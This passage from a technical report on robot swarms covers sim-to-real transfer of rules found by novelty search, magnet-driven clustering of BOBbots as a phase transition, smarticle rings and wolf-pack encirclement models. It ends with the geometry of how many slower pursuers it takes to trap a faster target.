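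The search ran for 100 generations of 50 rules and compared each behaviour with its 15 nearest neighbours in the archive. A clustering program then reduced the 5,000 archived rules to ten representatives. Mattson and colleagues did this three times with the network and three times with five hand-chosen measurements. On average, half of each set of ten produced no group behaviour, and the robots crashed into walls, stood still or drove about without a pattern. The rest fell into three kinds: dispersal, aggregation and "cyclic pursuit", in which the robots drive round in a ring. The network searches returned an average of two dispersal rules per run, but the searches with hand-chosen measurements returned none, because those measurements barely separated dispersal from aimless driving.

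That left 30 rules with a recognisable group behaviour, 15 from each method. Mattson and colleagues ran all of them on eight HeRo+ robots, which are mostly 3D-printed and cost about 80 dollars each, in an arena of 170 by 142 centimetres. For each rule, the robots started as close as possible to their positions in the simulation. Twenty of the 30 rules (67%, although the paper reports 70%) produced the simulated group behaviour at the first attempt. Within three attempts, 27 (90%) had done so, with no change to the rules or starting positions. These included all 15 rules from the network searches, so the three that failed were all found using hand-chosen measurements.

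Allowing three attempts is generous, since a rule that failed twice and worked once counts as a success. Success also depended only on whether the group formed the pattern, not on how closely each robot followed its simulated path.

### Calibrating the simulator

These success rates came after changes to both the robots and the simulator. When Mattson and colleagues first tried known ring-forming rules on the original HeRo robots, collisions stopped some robots and the others piled up behind them, so the team added a bumper to each robot. The infrared sensor missed half the robots 25 centimetres away, so they replaced it with a laser sensor that works up to 2 metres. They also limited the robots' speed to 9 centimetres per second, less than half the maximum, because the sensor missed robots at higher speeds. Finally, they adjusted the friction in the simulator until simulated collisions looked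 like real ones.

To measure the effect of these corrections, Mattson and colleagues ran three more searches in a simulator with almost none of them. The searches returned 18 rules that produced a group behaviour. Only 4 of the rules (22%) worked on the robots at the first attempt, and 5 (28%) worked within three attempts. Two of the behaviours never worked. In one, robots slid along the walls, which friction prevents real robots from doing. The other was a loose circling that Mattson and colleagues call milling, a word this report also uses for the neat ring. It depended on robots slipping past each other after head-on collisions, but the real robots got stuck. Neither behaviour appeared in the searches with the corrected simulator.

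The comparison involves several changes at once. In the uncorrected simulator, rules could use the robots' full speed, at which the real sensors miss other robots, so the lower speed limit may account for much of the improvement.

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, addressed the reality gap by making the simulated robots worse than the real ones, with larger errors in movement and a smaller field of view. If a pattern forms under those conditions, it should form on the real robots. They tested the milling rule this way on nine wheeled robots, each 15 centimetres across, and the robots milled in the first trial with all nine. At the speed and turning rate used, a lone robot drives in a circle of radius 20 centimetres, which is too small for nine robots of that size. The ring must therefore have been wider, so the robots must have had each other in view and turned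 left part of the time.

They then tried nine combinations of speed and turning rate. In five, the outcome matched the simulator's prediction. In the other four, the real robots milled more easily than the simulated ones.

### Can a search show that a behaviour is absent?

A search can show that a swarm is capable of a dangerous pattern, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. This limits how useful such searches are for certifying swarms.

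If someone watched all 6,000 of the randomly generated training videos and saw no dangerous pattern, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one rule in 2,000 produces one, since a more common pattern would probably have appeared at least once. This estimate would apply only to eight robots in that simulated arena for one minute, the length of each run. Novelty search doesn't support even that estimate, because it doesn't choose its rules at random.

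Novelty search also misses behaviours that its measurements can't distinguish. Dispersal was possible in the same simulator, but three searches with hand-chosen measurements found no example of it. A dangerous pattern with measurements similar to those of aimless driving could be missed in the same way, or lost when the clustering reduced 5,000 rules to ten.

People who deploy a swarm have usually already chosen a rule and need to know what it will do in different conditions. Mattson and colleagues varied the rule and kept the number of robots and the arena fixed. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega and colleagues did the reverse, and report that the milling rule produced six different outcomes, including a stable ring, a stretched ellipse, a pile-up and separate groups. But they looked for conditions that are sufficient for a pattern, and acknowledge that the same pattern may occur in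 conditions they haven't found. Someone checking for dangerous behaviour would need a guarantee that covers every condition.

Making the simulated robots worse doesn't help here either. It is a cautious choice when the pattern is wanted, because the real robots should then do better than the simulation, but it can lead us to underestimate the risk of an unwanted pattern. In four of nine cases, real robots milled more readily than the simulator indicated, so its results would have been falsely reassuring if milling had been dangerous.

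A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, as Steinberg and Solovey's does for every four-number rule. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and it can contain errors. A mistaken step in the 2014 proof for two robots went unnoticed for about ten years. A proof that a particular swarm cannot produce some behaviour would also have to allow for faulty robots, which can create patterns of their own.

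A faulty robot led Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) to a bull's-eye pattern, which they describe in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*. During a milling experiment, the robot kept failing to detect the one in front of it and drifting inwards, and the ring broke up and had to re-form. They went back to the simulator and gave one robot a different rule, which was to drive like the others when a robot was in view and spin on the spot when none was. This robot settled in the middle while the others circled it. The researchers write that they would have missed this pattern without the experiments on real robots.

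### Patterns nobody asked for

Gauci and colleagues found their rules by trying every combination on a grid of parameter values, Trianni and colleagues used artificial evolution, and Mattson and colleagues used novelty search. The milling rule came from earlier research, and people wrote the bull's-eye rule after watching a fault.

Gauci and colleagues wanted their robots to gather, as did Trianni and colleagues. Mattson and colleagues wanted no particular pattern, so nobody could say whether a behaviour was wanted until someone had looked at the ten representatives and chosen which to run. In ordinary evolution, designers express what they want in the fitness function before the search starts. In novelty search they do so mostly afterwards, and a bad choice could give the robots a harmful behaviour that no fitness function had rewarded.

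Researchers also foresaw only some of these behaviours. Gauci and colleagues expected some rule to gather the robots, but not one in which no robot approaches another. Nobody foresaw the bull's-eye. The three patterns that Mattson and colleagues deployed were already known from earlier work, although the program had no description of them.

In the TurboPi trials on real robots, dispersal was the most dependable pattern, while the ring was sensitive to a single extra robot. None of this work reports harm beyond robots getting stuck or a ring falling apart.

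## Robots that cluster and drift as physics predicts

The searches in the previous section involved running a swarm to see what it does. Physicists can often skip that step. They can predict when water will boil without following its molecules, because the average behaviour of very many similar particles depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Several research groups have tried to predict the behaviour of robots in the same way, and the most successful attempt used robots with no processor.

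### Toothbrush feet and loose magnets

*Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) describes BOBbots, short for "behaving, organizing, buzzing robots". Each is a 60-gram cylinder, 6 centimetres across, standing on two dog-toothbrush heads. A motor with an off-centre weight shakes the robot, and the bristles turn the shaking into movement in small, slightly irregular circles at about 5 centimetres a second. Loose magnets round the rim swivel so that robots always attract each other at close range. The more neighbours a robot touches, the more magnets hold it and the less often its own motion pulls it free.

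BOBbots follow a local rule that comes from their magnets instead of code. They stretch the definition of a robot swarm, because in their basic form they respond to their neighbours without sensing them.

The team designed the robots to imitate a mathematical model in which particles sit on a triangular lattice, a grid where every site has six neighbouring sites. No site holds more than one particle. The model repeats these steps:

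1. Pick a particle at random, and pick one of the six sites next to it at random.
2. If that site is occupied, leave the particle where it is.
3. If the site is empty, move the particle there with probability *λ*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of neighbours the particle has now.

The number *λ* sets the strength of the attraction. If *λ* is 4, a particle with no neighbours always moves to the empty site, a particle with one neighbour moves a quarter of the time, and a particle with three neighbours moves once in 64 attempts. In an earlier model, particles also compared their present neighbours with those they would have after the move, and could not make a move that split the group. Magnets can't enforce either rule, so the team removed both.

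The change did not alter the long-run result. Suppose a particle moves from a site with one neighbour to a site with three. The move has probability 1/*λ* and the return move 1/*λ*³, so the first move is *λ*² times as likely as the return. Over a long run, each arrangement therefore appears with a probability proportional to *λ*ᴱ, where *E* is the number of neighbouring pairs in it. Mathematicians can study that formula without running the model.

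### Why clusters appear at a threshold

The formula gives more weight to arrangements with many neighbouring pairs, but thirty particles can scatter across a large board in vastly more ways than they can form a tight cluster. They are likely to cluster only if the attraction is strong enough to make up for this difference.

A particle at the edge of a cluster typically touches about three others, so it accepts a move away with probability 1/*λ*³. A lone particle always accepts a move, so the cluster gains particles in proportion to the density of loose particles around it. Gains and losses roughly balance when the fraction of open sites that hold a particle equals 1/*λ*³. On a board of 3,000 sites, that means about 375 loose particles if *λ* is 2, 47 if it is 4, 14 if it is 6 and 3 if it is 10.

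With only 30 particles on the board and *λ* at 2 or 4, a cluster loses particles faster than it gains them until it disappears. When *λ* is 6, about 16 of the 30 stay in the cluster, and when it is 10, about 27 do. The change comes where 3,000/*λ*³ equals 30, at a *λ* of about 4.6. Stronger attraction makes almost no visible difference until *λ* passes that value, and then the cluster quickly takes in most of the group. Physicists call a sudden change like this a phase transition. On a more crowded board it comes at a lower *λ*. It is more gradual in small groups, partly because the edge of a small cluster curves sharply and offers fewer places with three neighbours.

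Li and colleagues proved that large numbers of particles almost certainly aggregate if *λ* is above 5.66 and almost certainly stay dispersed if it is between 0.98 and 1.02. They call an arrangement aggregated if some region of the board is nearly full, the rest is nearly empty, and the region's boundary is no longer than a constant times √*N*, where *N* is the number of particles. The limit on boundary length rules out long, stringy clusters, since a compact cluster's boundary grows only as the square root of its size.

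The proof for strong attraction compares each dispersed arrangement with one in which the scattered particles are gathered into a single cluster, which is far more probable. Many dispersed arrangements lead to the same cluster, but the proof sets an upper bound on how many. If *λ* is large enough, the gain in probability outweighs that number, so the combined probability of all dispersed arrangements is small. If *λ* is close to 1, all arrangements are almost equally likely, and hardly any contain a large, dense region.

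The proof does not cover values between 1.02 and 5.66, where the change must occur. Li and colleagues estimate the critical value at 1.33, using an equation for how mixtures separate. That looks too low, because 400 particles stayed dispersed at 1.5 in one of their own simulations. The lattice model is also equivalent to the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, whose exact solution on this lattice puts the change at 3 when half the sites are full.

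### From the lattice to the floor

Li and colleagues could not work out the magnet strength directly from *λ*, because *λ* is a parameter of the lattice model and real robots move in circles on a continuous floor. They linked the model to the robots through a detailed simulation that used measured values for mass, friction, speed and magnetic force. To measure the magnetic force, they hung one robot shell beneath another and added pellets to a cup until the lower shell fell.

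They then treated each half-circle that a simulated robot drove as one move on the lattice, and counted how often it gained or lost neighbours. The results closely followed the lattice rule, and *λ* grew exponentially with magnet strength. For example, if a magnet that holds 5 grams gave a *λ* of 2, a 10-gram magnet would give 4 and a 19-gram magnet about 14, so the change looks abrupt as the magnets get stronger.

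The team ran 30 real robots in an arena, blowing air inwards from the edges to keep them from collecting along the walls. With 5-gram magnets the robots stayed dispersed, and with 19-gram magnets most of them joined one cluster. As magnet strength increased, the size of the largest cluster rose suddenly and then levelled off, both in the experiments and in the simulation. The simulation covered every strength from 1 to 35 grams, with 150 runs at each.

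The robots' agreement with the lattice is good but indirect, because Li and colleagues compared the lattice with the simulation and the simulation with the robots. The theory predicted two regimes and the shape of the curve. The simulation was needed to link magnet strength to *λ* and so find how many grams of magnetic force separate the two regimes.

The shape of the clusters fitted the theory less well. In a compact cluster, the number of robots on the edge should grow as cluster size to the power 0.5. In simulations of 400 robots the power was 0.66 ± 0.07, so the clusters were more ragged than predicted. Removing the arena walls from the simulation lowered the power to 0.59, but with a larger uncertainty of ± 0.18. Li and colleagues also attribute the mismatch to the robots' circular paths, which do not satisfy the balance between forward and return moves that the theory assumes.

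The team also predicted how many neighbours robots would collect if contact slowed them down. Faster robots break free of their neighbours more easily, so speed works against the magnets much as heat does. The team fitted robots with simple contact switches that cut the motor's power by about 70% when another robot pressed on them. A robot with neighbours therefore slows down, stays longer and collects more. The team worked out where this process should settle from two curves, one giving the number of neighbours at each speed and the other giving the speed for each number of neighbours. Ten robots with weak 3-gram magnets settled at about the predicted number of neighbours.

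None of this predicts where an individual robot will go. In simulation, Li and colleagues moved one robot's starting position by half a millimetre. Its path matched the original for about 30 seconds, but after a minute the robot was in a completely different place. To find out which robots will end up in the cluster, we have to simulate them step by step, which is weak emergence in the looser, practical sense. We can predict the cluster's size without such a simulation once *λ* is known.

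The clusters could also move objects. The team put a 60-gram box in the arena, and over 12 minutes robots with strong magnets moved it a median of 7.9 centimetres, compared with 0.9 centimetres for robots with weak magnets. BOBbots cannot detect the box, but a cluster pushes harder than scattered robots because its members' forces add up. In 24 of 100 simulated runs with strong magnets, however, the cluster formed elsewhere and never touched the box. Switching off the attraction from time to time, so that the cluster dissolved and formed again, raised the success rate.

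### Flapping robots in a ring

BOBbots move by themselves, but in another experiment from the same laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the robots could not travel on their own. In *Locomoting robots composed of immobile robots*, Warkentin, Savoie and Goldman (2018) used "smarticles", short for smart active particles. A smarticle is a row of three links, 14 centimetres long when straight. The middle link rests on the floor, and motors swing the two outer links through a fixed cycle. These arms sit just above the floor and have nothing to push against, so a lone smarticle flaps on the spot.

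Warkentin and colleagues put several smarticles inside a loose ring. The arms struck other smarticles and the ring, and these collisions moved the ring about at random. Then the team added a response to light, which makes the rule:

- If the light sensors detect bright light, hold the arms straight and stop.
- Otherwise, keep flapping.

The smarticle nearest the lamp shaded the others, so usually only one stopped. This is a form of stigmergy, since a robot changes the light that reaches its neighbours. With one side of the group at rest, the collisions were no longer evenly spread, and the ring drifted. The rule includes no instruction to travel or to move in a particular direction.

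The direction depended on the smarticles' casing. When the light sensors were fully exposed, the ring moved towards the lamp in 49 of 62 trials. When small shrouds surrounded the sensors, it did so in only 21 of 64 trials and moved away in the other two-thirds or so. Neither result is plausibly due to chance, but the casing doesn't reliably predict the direction of a single trial.

Warkentin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the altered shape of the casing, which may change how the robots strike each other. They did not isolate that cause, and the lighting, which also differed, could have mattered too. When the sensors were exposed, an experimenter aimed the lamp by hand at the nearest smarticle, whereas the shrouded smarticles faced a fixed bar of lights. Without settling the cause, the team still used the drift to steer a ring of shrouded smarticles. They lit three lights one at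 a time to drive the ring to the right, back to the left and then down, tracing a letter T.

This success is weaker evidence than the BOBbots' clusters that physics can predict the robots' behaviour. The team measured which way the ring drifted and then relied on that drift, leaving the physics of the collisions for later work. Li and colleagues consider rings of smarticles much harder to analyse than BOBbots, because their many moving parts produce chaotic collisions and short-lived patterns.

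### Low rattling

Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, proposed that a collection as disorderly as this one should spend most of its time in arrangements where rattling is low. Rattling is their term for how violently and randomly collisions disturb the group in a given arrangement. They don't try to work out what every collision does.

Suppose a group of robots has two possible arrangements, one ragged and one neat, and collisions switch it back and forth between them. If the ragged arrangement lasts 2 seconds on average and the neat one lasts 20, the group spends 20 of every 22 seconds, or 91% of its time, in the neat arrangement. No force pulls the robots into the neat arrangement; they spend more time there because collisions take longer to break it up.

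For an arrangement *q*, the principle gives the long-run probability as

*p*(*q*) ∝ e^(−*γR*(*q*)), with *R*(*q*) = ½ ln det *C*(*q*).

Here *C* is a matrix that records how much the group's movements vary and how much they vary together, and its determinant measures the total random spread. *γ* is a constant that depends on the system. Robots that move fast but in step have low rattling, because each movement largely determines the others.

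The formula resembles the one for the lattice, but it uses rattling in place of the count of neighbouring pairs. Experimenters can measure an arrangement's rattling in short trials that start from it, then estimate how much of the time the group will spend in that arrangement, without waiting for the group to settle.

Chvykov and colleagues tested the principle on smarticles in a ring. The group repeatedly fell into orderly "dances", and it occupied arrangements with less rattling more often. Changing the arms' movement pattern changed which dances lasted. The agreement is statistical, so rattling can be used to estimate which arrangements are likely to persist, but not when the group will reach one or which it will reach first. The principle also assumes that the motion is messy enough to treat as largely random, so it may not apply to a group with a few simple, regular movements.

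### A swarm as a density

Another approach ignores arrangements and keeps track only of how many robots occupy each part of the floor. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, use this description in a system called PhySwarm, which is meant for tasks with several stages. In one task, for example, robots search for food, approach it, carry it to a nest and follow trails. Jin and colleagues call each of these modes a "phase", though it has nothing to do with the phases of water. For each mode *s*, the density *ρ*ₛ, roughly the number of robots per square metre in that mode, obeys

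∂*ρ*ₛ/∂*t* = −∇·(*u*ₛ*ρ*ₛ) + ∇·(*D*ₛ∇*ρ*ₛ) + *R*ₛ.

The left side is the rate at which the density changes at a given place. The right side lists three reasons why it might.

**Advection**, −∇·(*u*ₛ*ρ*ₛ), describes robots moving in a common direction at velocity *u*ₛ. For example, robots might drive right along a corridor at 0.1 metres per second, with 4 robots per metre at the left end of a section and 2 per metre at the right end. On average, 0.4 robots then enter the section and 0.2 leave each second, a net gain of 0.2.

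The **diffusion** term, ∇·(*D*ₛ∇*ρ*ₛ), describes spreading from crowded places to emptier ones. The larger *D*ₛ is, the faster crowds thin out. In many physical systems, diffusion comes from random motion, but PhySwarm's robots estimate the local crowding and move away from it.

The **reaction** term, *R*ₛ, accounts for robots that change mode. Suppose 6 robots are searching and 2 are carrying food, and that each second a searcher has a 10% chance of becoming a carrier and a carrier a 20% chance of becoming a searcher. On average, 0.6 robots per second start carrying and 0.4 go back to searching, so the number searching falls by 0.2 per second and the number carrying rises by 0.2. The reaction terms for all modes add up to zero, because switching modes doesn't create or remove robots.

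The density describes the swarm as a whole, but each robot needs its own velocity. PhySwarm sets this to *u*ₛ − (*D*ₛ/*ρ*ₛ)∇*ρ*ₛ, which is the common motion plus a term that moves the robot toward less crowded areas. In practice, the robot uses an estimate of the density around it. A neural network on each robot takes in what the robot senses and remembers, and sets the strength of attractions and repulsions (such as attraction to the nest), the diffusion coefficient, and the rates of switching between modes. Jin and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with an added penalty whenever the simulated swarm departed from the density equation.

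The equation therefore restricts what the robots can learn rather than predicting a pattern that nobody planned. The designers also supplied much by hand, including the list of modes, the permitted switches and the attractions. In a second task, the robots form a circle, squeeze through a corridor and form the circle again, but the designers wrote the circle into the system as a target. The route between food and nest in the foraging task is more plausibly unspecified, since the designers gave the robots the attractions but not the path.

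In simulation, PhySwarm delivered more food than a hand-written controller and than versions of itself with fixed settings. The third task was search and rescue, in which some robots form a communication chain between a base and a target. Jin and colleagues ran all three tasks on eight real e-pucks, the small wheeled robots that Gauci and colleagues used, in a 3-by-1-metre arena. An overhead camera recorded the robots' positions but did not guide them. The team presents the real-robot trials in one video per task, which can show that the robots are able to do the task but not how often they succeed.

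Eight robots is also a small number for this method. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that density estimates become less reliable for very small or scattered swarms. In the foraging task, eight robots divide among four modes, so each density estimate relies on an average of two robots. The simulations used up to 48 robots, which is closer to the conditions the equation describes.

### Pairs that should have come apart

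These methods need many robots because they rely on averages, and the robots must be similar enough for one *λ* or one *D* to describe them all. Researchers must also know or measure how the robots affect each other. The predictions cover patterns that persist, not the brief events that lead to them.

*Collision Induced Binding and Transport of Shape Changing Robot Pairs* (2025) describes experiments with seven smarticles packed closely together, with no ring around them. When a short tone sounded, they began flapping their arms in unison. In 97 of 151 trials (64%), two of the robots stayed together and travelled as a pair for at least 100 arm cycles, although the researchers had expected collisions to push the robots apart until none were touching. Each collision does push the robots apart, but the timing of successive collisions can keep a pair together. Simulations reproduced the two arrangements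 in which pairs travelled, with the robots pointing either nearly the same way or nearly opposite ways.

*Gliders in shape-changing active matter* (2022) had already described such pairs and named them after the small travelling patterns in the Game of Life. Like those patterns, the pairs are hard to deduce from the rule, because a slight change in angle can decide whether a collision happens. A theory of averages would overlook a travelling pair, but that pair may be what matters for safety, so a formal check of a swarm has to cover rare events as well as typical ones.

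### From designed clusters to accidental pairs

People designed the BOBbots' rule and wrote the smarticles' instructions, while PhySwarm's robots learned to set the quantities in an equation that people had chosen. Li and colleagues wanted clusters, and Warkentin and colleagues wanted a ring that responded to light. Nobody was trying to produce the travelling pairs when they first appeared, although a pair that moves itself could be useful.

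Li and colleagues predicted the clusters, first by proof and then by simulation. The smarticle team expected some drift but had to find its direction by experiment. The researchers who worked with the seven loose smarticles expected the opposite of what happened.

Clustering worked well on 30 real robots despite their uneven speeds and magnets. Real robots also showed the drift, but only as a tendency over many trials. The experiments caused no reported harm. Groups that failed usually did nothing useful, such as a cluster turning on the spot without reaching the box.

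## Pursuers that surround a target by keeping their distance

In encirclement, pursuers spread out round a moving target to cover its escape routes, which makes it easier to catch. Wolves and lions surround large prey this way. Simulated pursuers can do the same by following rules that include no plan and don't specify a ring, although some explanations of how wolves and lions hunt assume that a pack needs a hierarchy and an ability to plan.

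### Two rules for a wolf pack

Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011), in *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations*, gave every simulated wolf the same two rules:

1. Move towards the prey until it is a minimum safe distance away.
2. When close enough to the prey, move away from the other wolves that are near the safe distance.

The wolves are interchangeable, have no leader and send each other no messages. Each needs to know only where the other animals are. The pack tracked the prey, chased it and surrounded it until it stopped moving.

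The simulation also produced something that looked like an ambush. According to *Wolf hunting strategy follows simple rules* (2011), a news report on the work, when the prey tried to break away from a pack of five, a wolf sometimes seemed to be lying in wait for it. The wolf had drawn back to keep its distance from the others, and this happened to put it in the prey's path. Neither rule involves predicting where the prey will go. The report adds that the simulation does not prove that real wolves lack foresight. The two rules are enough to produce the behaviour, but real wolves may produce it in another way.

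### How keeping apart makes a ring

The same research group later expressed the two rules as forces in *Group Size Effect on the Success of Wolves Hunting* (Escobedo, Dutykh and colleagues, 2015). In this model, the prey attracts a wolf beyond the safe distance and repels one inside it. This force acts along the line between the two animals, so it can move a wolf closer or farther away but not sideways round the prey.

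The second rule produces sideways movement. Two wolves push each other apart more strongly the closer they are to each other. The push also depends on their distance from the prey. It is strongest when both are at a particular distance, the "avoidance distance", and fades when either wolf is much nearer or farther.

Suppose three wolves reach the same distance from the prey, all on one side of it. Seen from the prey, the middle wolf has one neighbour 40 degrees to its left and another 100 degrees to its right. Both push it sideways, but the push from the left is a little over three times as strong, so the wolf moves right, into the wider gap. The two outer wolves move away from it, towards the empty side. The sideways pushes on each wolf cancel only when the three are evenly spaced around the prey, 120 degrees apart.

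The forces also fix the size of the ring. A near neighbour pushes a wolf hard but mostly sideways, while a wolf on the far side pushes weakly but straight outwards. The outward parts of these pushes are equal, so each additional wolf adds the same amount. For *N* wolves at distance *R* from the prey, with safe distance *s* and avoidance distance *a*, the strengths that Escobedo and colleagues list balance when

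1 − *s*²/*R*² = ((*N* − 1)/8) × e^(−(*R* − *a*)²).

With seven wolves, a safe distance of 1.25 and an avoidance distance of 1.5 (in the model's own units), the two sides balance at an *R* of about 1.97. The simulated pack settled into a seven-sided ring of that radius. The wolves stand well outside the safe distance because avoiding one another pushes them outwards.

The wolves in the model are not attracted to one another. Escobedo, Muro and colleagues (2014) point out in *Group size, individual role differentiation and effectiveness of cooperation* that realistic groupings form anyway. The pack stays together because every wolf is following the same prey.

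### One wolf too many

The equation gives the radius at which the forces balance, but doesn't show whether the ring will survive a small disturbance. Escobedo and colleagues tested this in simulations. The ring always held with up to five wolves, but with six or more it broke whenever the safe distance fell below a threshold, about 1.14 for six wolves, 1.21 for seven and 1.29 for eight. The wolves then split into two or more rings, one inside another.

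At a safe distance of 1.25, for example, seven wolves form a single ring. If an eighth joins, some wolves settle 1.88 from the prey and others 2.24, although the forces would also balance if all eight formed one evenly spaced ring at 2.07. The wolves are still identical, but those in the inner ring can reach the prey first if it collapses, while those in the outer ring are safer from a last kick. An observer could easily take this for a division of labour.

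Escobedo and colleagues think the split disrupts the hunt and explains why larger packs do not always do better. In Yellowstone National Park, field researchers found that wolves' hunting success stopped improving at a pack size of about four for elk and about eleven for bison. With distances chosen to represent each prey, the model gives a best pack size of five for elk and eleven for bison.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the modellers chose the distances without field measurements. With other distances, the best pack size can fall instead of rising as prey become more dangerous, and in one of the modellers' own examples it drops from eight to seven. The field researchers had also proposed a different explanation for the elk hunts, that wolves in large packs hold back to avoid injury. Whatever the wolves' motives, a rule that reliably surrounds a target with five robots may fail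 to keep an even ring with eight.

### Chasing something faster

Surrounding a target is harder if it can outrun every pursuer. Janosov, Virágh and colleagues (2017), in *Group chasing tactics*, simulated chasers with a top speed of 6 metres per second and a target that could reach 8. Unlike earlier models, their model also capped every animal's acceleration at 6 metres per second squared, disturbed every movement with random noise, and made each animal react to where the others had been a moment earlier.

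A chaser's velocity combines four parts:

- It heads for the nearest target, partly matching the target's velocity.
- It moves away from other chasers within a set range. The strength of this repulsion runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as strong as the pull of the target).
- It swerves to avoid another chaser less than a metre away.
- It turns back at the edge of the arena, a circle 150 metres in radius.

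In some runs the chasers also predicted the target's movement, at most a few seconds ahead. Each aimed for the point where it would meet the target if the target kept its current course.

The target ran from every chaser within its sensing range, giving more weight to the nearer ones. It could also zigzag at random. When it reached the wall, it ran along it, unless it calculated that it could slip between the two nearest chasers before they closed the gap.

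Without the repulsion, all the chasers ran for the same spot and ended up in a tail behind the target. The repulsion spreads them out before they arrive. Suppose three run side by side towards a distant target with the repulsion at 0.86. The pushes on the middle chaser cancel, so it runs straight ahead. The repulsion pushes each outer chaser sideways, so it heads about 41 degrees outwards. The target then has pursuers behind it and on both sides, and the outer two turn inwards as they draw level with it. If the repulsion is as strong as the pull, the chasers lock into a regular grid that a single target cannot disturb, and their success rate falls sharply.

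One or two chasers never caught the target, but three with well-chosen settings caught it in every run. Three was also the best number on a flat surface by the score that Janosov and colleagues used. They divided the share of successful chases by the average length of a chase (as a fraction of the ten minutes allowed) and by the number of chasers, because a larger pack has to split its food more ways. Three chasers that always succeed in 60 seconds score 1/(0.1 × 3), or about 3.3. Four that always succeed would have to take under 45 seconds to score higher. A designer who cared only about catching the target quickly might prefer more than three. In three dimensions five did best, although three were again enough once the model included a one-second delay and the chasers could predict.

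Delay hurt the pursuers' performance more than noise did. With a five-second delay and little prediction, they failed completely, but they succeeded when they predicted far enough ahead to make up for the delay. Random disturbances as strong as a moderate wind barely changed the results.

The chasers sometimes encircled the target too, although the best trio usually didn't need to. It caught the target very quickly by running along paths that blocked its exits. Groups with middling settings chased the target back and forth across the arena for longer, and sometimes formed a ring around it. Nine chasers could do so quickly. Janosov and colleagues call this encirclement emergent, and the label fits because the rule doesn't specify angles, positions on a circle or the number of exits.

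Other hand-written rules have produced similar effects. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* cites a finding that "lazy" chasers, which wander at random while staying roughly in place, can improve the whole group's hunting by helping the active chasers spontaneously form a pincer movement.

The chasers of Janosov and colleagues are not quite a robot swarm as this report uses the term, because every agent can see all the others across the whole arena. The target also had only one programmed way of escaping. In three dimensions, a target that stopped zigzagging while the chasers were still more than 20 metres away always escaped.

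### How many pursuers close every exit

A ring of pursuers traps a target if it leaves no gap through which the target can escape. Whether there is a gap depends mainly on speed. Suppose the target runs in a straight line at speed *e*, and a pursuer tries to intercept it at a lower speed *p*. If the target runs directly at the pursuer, they meet. If it runs at a slight angle, the pursuer can still cut it off by moving sideways. Beyond a certain angle, the target gets past before the pursuer can intercept it.

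The starting positions of the target and the pursuer form a triangle with the point where they meet. Both reach that point in the same time, so the target travels a distance proportional to *e* and the pursuer one proportional to *p*. By the sine rule, the pursuer must set off at an angle *φ* from the line joining their starting positions, where sin *φ* = (*e*/*p*) sin *θ* and *θ* is the target's angle from the same line. A sine cannot exceed 1, so they can meet only if sin *θ* is at most *p*/*e*. The pursuer can therefore intercept a target heading in any direction within arcsin(*p*/*e*) on either side of the line.

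If the target is twice as fast, this half-angle is 30 degrees. Suppose the pursuer is 100 metres away and the target runs 30 degrees to one side of the pursuer. The pursuer can meet it by running 58 metres while the target runs 115. If the target runs at 31 degrees instead, the pursuer cannot reach it in time. The angle doesn't depend on the distance, because doubling the distance doubles every side of the triangle.

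Closing every exit at the outset therefore takes at least 180/arcsin(*p*/*e*) pursuers, with the angle in degrees and the result rounded up.

| Target's speed compared with a pursuer's | Directions one pursuer covers | Fewest pursuers that close every exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 97 degrees | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 84 degrees | 5 |
| 2 times | 60 degrees | 6 |
| 3 times | 39 degrees | 10 |

For a target 1.5 times as fast as its pursuers, the formula gives 4.3, so five pursuers close the ring with a total of 58 degrees of overlap. For a target twice as fast, it gives six, so six pursuers have no overlap and close every exit only if they stand exactly 60 degrees apart.

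The first row matches the speeds that Janosov and colleagues used, yet three of their chasers were enough because a target beside the wall can run in only about 180 degrees of directions. Two chasers cover 194 degrees, just 14 more than needed, so they must stand in almost exactly the right places. Three cover 292 degrees and have plenty of room for error. This fits the finding that two chasers always failed and three could always succeed, although the formula ignores delay and acceleration. The review *Non-Markovian and Collective Search Strategies* (2023) notes that animals also frequently catch faster prey when it runs into obstacles or walls.

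### Why a closed ring can open again

The count assumes that the target runs in a straight line. If it turns, it can open a ring that was closed when it started running.

Suppose six pursuers stand exactly 60 degrees apart on a circle, 100 metres from a target that is twice as fast as they are. If the target runs at the middle of one gap, the two pursuers beside that gap must head at once for the point where they can just meet it, 115 metres from the centre. As they move, they still cover every direction within 60 degrees of the target's path.

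The next pursuer on either side began at right angles to that path. By the time the target has run 50 metres, this pursuer has run only 25. Even if it ran in the best possible direction, it is now slightly behind the target, about 104 degrees from the target's heading, and cannot block any course within 74 degrees of that heading. Courses between 60 and 74 degrees are therefore open, and if the target turns 67 degrees and runs straight, none of the six can reach it.

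More pursuers would delay this but could not rule it out. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, cite an earlier proof that a faster target can avoid any number of slower pursuers if capture requires one of them to reach its exact position. Pursuers can guarantee a capture only if they can seize the target from a short distance away, for example with an arm.

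Fang and colleagues worked out a starting arrangement that guarantees capture. The target must be inside a polygon with a pursuer at each corner, and neighbouring pursuers must be no farther apart than 2*c* × *p*/*e*, where *c* is the reach. Every point on the line between two neighbours is then within reach of at least one of them, so the target cannot cross the line without coming close enough to be seized. The factor *p*/*e* reduces the maximum spacing further so that the directions the two pursuers cover also overlap. Each pursuer then keeps within this maximum distance of its neighbours as it closes in.

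This guarantee takes many more robots. In one simulation, Fang and colleagues placed twelve pursuers 10 metres from the centre, each with a reach of 3.1 metres and 95% of the target's speed. Their condition requires at least eleven pursuers at that distance, whereas three are enough to cover every direction at the outset. If the target were twice as fast as the pursuers, six would be enough to cover every direction at the outset, but the condition would require 21. A larger ring also needs more pursuers, because the permitted spacing stays the same.

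The guarantee comes from a proof about points that can change direction instantly. Real robots need time to turn, and so do real targets.

### Rings written into the rule

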